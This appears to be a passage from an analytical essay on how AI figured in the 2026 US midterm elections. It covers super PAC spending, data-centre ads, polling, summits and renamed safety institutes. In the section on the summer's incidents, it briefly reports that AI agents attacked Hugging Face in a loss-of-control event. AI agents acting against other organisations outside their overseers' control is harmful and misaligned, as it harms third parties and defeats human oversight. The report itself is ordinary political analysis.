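| Belief | Answers to the same question over time | The public became warier of AI, but there is little sign that safety advocates stopped fearing catastrophe |
| Law | What new statutes cover | State laws on frontier AI still dealt with catastrophic risk, while local measures restricted data centres |

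Political messaging and legislation therefore came to focus on different issues. Illinois passed its audit requirement, which addresses catastrophic risk, in the same summer that ads about data centres became common.

### Summits and safety institutes

Governments began to change their language before the American campaigns did, as the names of the four big international AI summits partly show.

| Date | Place | Name | Emphasis |
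|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Britain | AI Safety Summit | Dangers from the most capable models |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Investment, jobs, the environment and AI for the public interest |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | "People, planet and progress" |

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

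Each host country sets its own summit's agenda, so the summits' names are only weak evidence that governments everywhere changed their minds. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI.

The British and American safety institutes also dropped the word "safety" from their names, but didn't turn to everyday harms. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute did add work on AI-enabled crimes, including fraud and images of child abuse.

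In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he still asked the centre to study cyber, biological and chemical risks. The two governments dropped "safety" from the names partly because they associated it with bias and speech, but they kept much of the work on catastrophic risk.

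### The rival super PACs

In the United States, much of the money for the 2026 fight over AI went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC of the crypto industry. The strategy is to build up a huge fund, punish candidates who want regulation and reward friends in both parties.

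Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). By its own account, the network had already raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

Public First supports stricter rules. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million to the network, and Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Even with that restriction, a gift for policy work could free other donors' money for campaigns.

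A looser group of populists also campaigned for regulation. Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and a former aide to Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage says these groups mainly object to who controls AI, and that they want to make it politically damaging to accept the industry's money.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Bores was far from leading the race before the attack, and that the attack boosted his campaign.

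By the June vote, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher. The result is only weak evidence that voters opposed safety rules, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Other legislators may still have learned from the race that sponsoring such a law can attract millions of dollars in attacks.

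The win also created problems for Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the race mobilised safety donors. In October Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future, also distanced himself from the network.

### What the spending totals count

Published estimates of how much AI groups spent range from about $50 million to more than $500 million, mainly because they count different things. The highest estimate, $520 million, comes from *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) and combines AI and crypto money.

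| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Federal filings of AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November: $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist side | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| About $117 million | At least $54 million from Leading the Future, plus more than $63 million by Public First's own count | NDTV Profit |
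| $520 million | AI and crypto together | Gallagher |

The $117 million total may be higher than the amount in federal filings because it includes state races and other spending that they leave out. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.

Sources give different totals even for the money in the Bores race. Sledge found $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records, while Ynet counts $19 million from all of Bores's pro-regulation supporters and $8 million from his opponents.

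In both counts that separate the two sides, groups that wanted stricter rules spent more than groups that wanted lighter ones. But the donors' other political spending was much larger. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. None of the AI totals includes all of this money, much of which had other purposes.

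### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future, the industry's network, backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. The industry's network mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway, so its higher success rate (85%, against 59% for Public First) doesn't show that it was more effective.

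Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 wins even if its money has no effect.

Gage reports that Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where linked committees spent $4.8 million on Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which also suggests that the candidates' party mattered more than the network's support.

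The populist groups claimed that all 11 of their targets lost, but both groups had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were only ten candidates. If each had an 85% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 20% of the time. The chance would be higher in practice because races tend to swing together. One target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat.

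Backing a winning candidate also doesn't guarantee that candidate's vote on AI policy. Donalds supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### Electricity bills and children in the ads

Data centres were a campaign issue before 2026. In November 2025, the Democrat Peter Hubbard beat a Republican on Georgia's utility commission by 26 points after attacking "sweetheart deals" for data centres. The Blaze's *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard* quotes him as ranking affordability first and data centres a close second.

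NPR found only a handful of political ads mentioning data centres in January 2026, but 62 in June and about 164 in August. The main complaints in them were about tax breaks and rising electricity bills. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads on the subject by late September.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) covers a wider set of messages. The group, which campaigns against big technology companies, searched ads from July to October for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". It found matching ads in 136 federal and governors' races. Some ads also called for protecting children online, warned of AI's dangers or accused companies of using AI to deny health coverage.

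| Total | Ads it counts | Democratic and Republican shares |
|---|---|---|
| $45 million (NPR) | Ads mentioning data centres, January to August | $21 million and $22 million |
| $173 million (Otterbein and Thompson) | Ads about data centres in the general election | $140 million and $28 million |
| Over $103 million (Ynet) | 659 ads on data centres and 387 attacking technology giants | Ynet gives no comparable Republican figure |
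| $60 million (Tech Oversight) | Ads on AI and holding technology companies to account, in more than 130 races | Democratic campaigns used the theme over four times as often |

None of these counts separates out ads about jobs, and Tech Oversight's published search terms include neither "jobs" nor "extinction". The counts are good evidence that data centres became a major theme, but they don't reliably show how often candidates discussed unemployment or catastrophe.

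The industry changed its message too. Meta ran ads that presented data centres as a source of jobs in farming towns. One of Leading the Future's first candidate ads, for a Texas Republican, promised to promote "American technology investment" but never mentioned AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By the general election, the firm AdImpact couldn't identify any ad that openly argued for data centres.

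### How 56% and 3% can both be right

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In NBC's October poll, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that people used the 3% figure to argue that the issue hardly mattered.

| What the poll asked | Result |
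|---|---|
| How much AI and data centres mattered to the vote | 56% crucial or major |
| The country's single most important issue | 3% |
| Policy priorities, in Boudreau's September poll | 16% named AI, more than double the December share |
| A data centre in the respondent's own community | 72% opposed |

The first question lets voters give high ratings to as many issues as they like, while the second makes them choose one. Suppose there are ten issues and each voter calls six of them crucial or major. The average issue then gets 60% on the first question and 10% on the second, so a score of 56% on the first would be slightly below average.

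*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) makes a similar point about the real exit poll, in which more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

The choice of categories also affects poll results. A voter angry that a data centre raised her electricity bill may choose "cost of living" if she can name only one issue. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show whether a voter was thinking about data-centre noise, her job or a rogue model. The 72% figure reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) measures opposition but not how much people care.

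The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) reports that AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues in a *New York Times*/Siena survey. The article cites Adam Kovacevich, who has a reason to prefer that poll because he founded a group friendly to the technology industry. But the polls agree that most voters disliked data centres and few put them above the economy.

### Why the elections can't show what AI policy caused

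Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won the Senate in a year when voters had many reasons to be unhappy. President Trump's approval was 38% in the CBS News (2026) exit poll, and Hot Air attributed the result more to high gas prices and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz than to AI. Wiblin thinks AI may have been the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash. His guess is consistent with the polls, but the election results can't confirm it.

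Measuring the effect of AI policy on votes requires knowing how the same districts would have voted without it. Comparing candidates doesn't show this, because campaigns choose where to run their ads. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, but they may simply have been in closer races, since a candidate who leads by 20 points needs few ads.

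A popular issue may also have little effect on an election if both parties take the same side. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their community but still voted Republican. Some may have trusted Republican candidates to restrict data centres, and others probably cared more about other issues.

The local ballot measures are better evidence because voters decided on data centres directly. Voters went against the industry in 39 or 40 of 41 cases, depending on the count. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. The results show strong opposition to local construction in those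 places, but they do not measure support for auditing frontier models.

### The summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon

Catastrophic risk returned to the political debate while the data-centre campaign was still growing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, politicians could cite an actual loss-of-control event. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

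His resignation is hard to explain if such warnings are marketing, because he left the company that could profit from them and apparently gave up money to do so. His sincerity doesn't show that he was right, and other researchers with access to similar information stayed.

In Wiblin's judgment, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress for action. The calls for a pause or a ban that followed in September, including Amodei's essay and the Sanders-Casar bill, are consistent with this view. But the two incidents can't explain the start of the data-centre campaign, because the ads were already increasing in June.

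By election night some politicians were citing the risk of extinction as another reason to distrust AI companies. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own product "risks human extinction". Representative Greg Casar said the new House majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

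### Voters, parties and partisanship

Voters' views on AI regulation are not very partisan. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Wiblin puts the share among Republicans at almost 80%. He also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Gold cites a Pew survey in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

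The Gallup question is easy to agree with. It combines safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and doesn't mention China, higher prices or the power to shut down a model. Support for a particular bill could be much lower.

Data centres divide voters a little more. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll that NPR cites, two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose one in their community.

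The parties' campaigns diverged much further during 2026. Their spending on data-centre ads was almost equal until August, but Democrats accounted for five times as much as Republicans in the general election. The two counts don't cover exactly the same races, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Democrats were better placed to use the issue because Trump was defending data centres and opposing new guardrails.

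A post-election poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Boudreau had found in September that many people trusted neither party on the subject.

Republican politicians remain divided. Texas governor Greg Abbott called for restrictions on data centres, and several Republican senators want federal safety rules. The greater risk for safety advocates is that Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. The Dossier's *The ‘Trust and Safety’ Regime Wants Its Power Back* already describes it as "a political project" to bring back censorship. Most of the Republicans whom Public First backed also lost, which leaves fewer of them in Congress to argue otherwise.

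### Which messages persuade

Good published experiments on which AI messages win votes are hard to find. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction experiments measured how people rated various risks, not how they would vote or which laws they would support. Campaigns test their own ads but rarely publish the results.

Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have paid for these messages unless their tests had gone well. The spending is reasonable evidence that campaign staff expected the messages to work. However, campaigns copy each other, and a test can show that an ad about data centres beats an ad about taxes without showing that it changes many votes. Shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centres were performing poorly, according to *Reason*.

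A useful experiment would randomly show voters an ad about extinction, jobs, children or data centres, or something unrelated as a control, then ask about their vote and specific laws. The groups would have to be large. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 4.4 percentage points, which is probably larger than the effect of most ads. With 5,000 in each group, it falls to about two points.

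The questions about laws are especially important for safety advocates, because an ad about electricity bills could be the best way to elect a candidate and still do nothing to help pass an audit requirement.

### What safety advocates gain and lose

By campaigning on everyday concerns, safety advocates gain voters and allies they could not reach with arguments about superintelligence. These campaigns also make politicians less afraid of the industry's money. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear spending by AI companies. A legislator who won by promising to stand up to those companies may find it easier to vote for a frontier safety law too.

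But the laws that such a campaign produces may do little about catastrophic risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, give this warning about limits on data centres. Blocking a data centre in one town doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the company may build elsewhere. Cato mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

Local bans could slow frontier development if companies had nowhere else to build, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a developer plans to triple its computing power in a year, and bans block a fifth of the total it expected to have. It ends the year with 2.4 times its original computing power instead of three times. At the planned rate of growth, it would reach its original target less than two and a half months late.

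The campaign also creates awkward alliances. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the Public First network, and it needs data centres to train its own models. Voters who joined the movement to stop construction may feel misled if its leaders support companies that build more. Advocates who mainly fear extinction but talk mostly about electricity bills make it easy for opponents to question their honesty. They could reduce that risk by saying openly that they care about both.

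Everyday grievances can also be settled without regulating AI safety. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular position his party had found was to allow data centres "as long as they pay for their own energy". If companies agreed to that, many voters would have what they wanted, and safety advocates could lose much of their coalition without gaining any rules on dangerous models.
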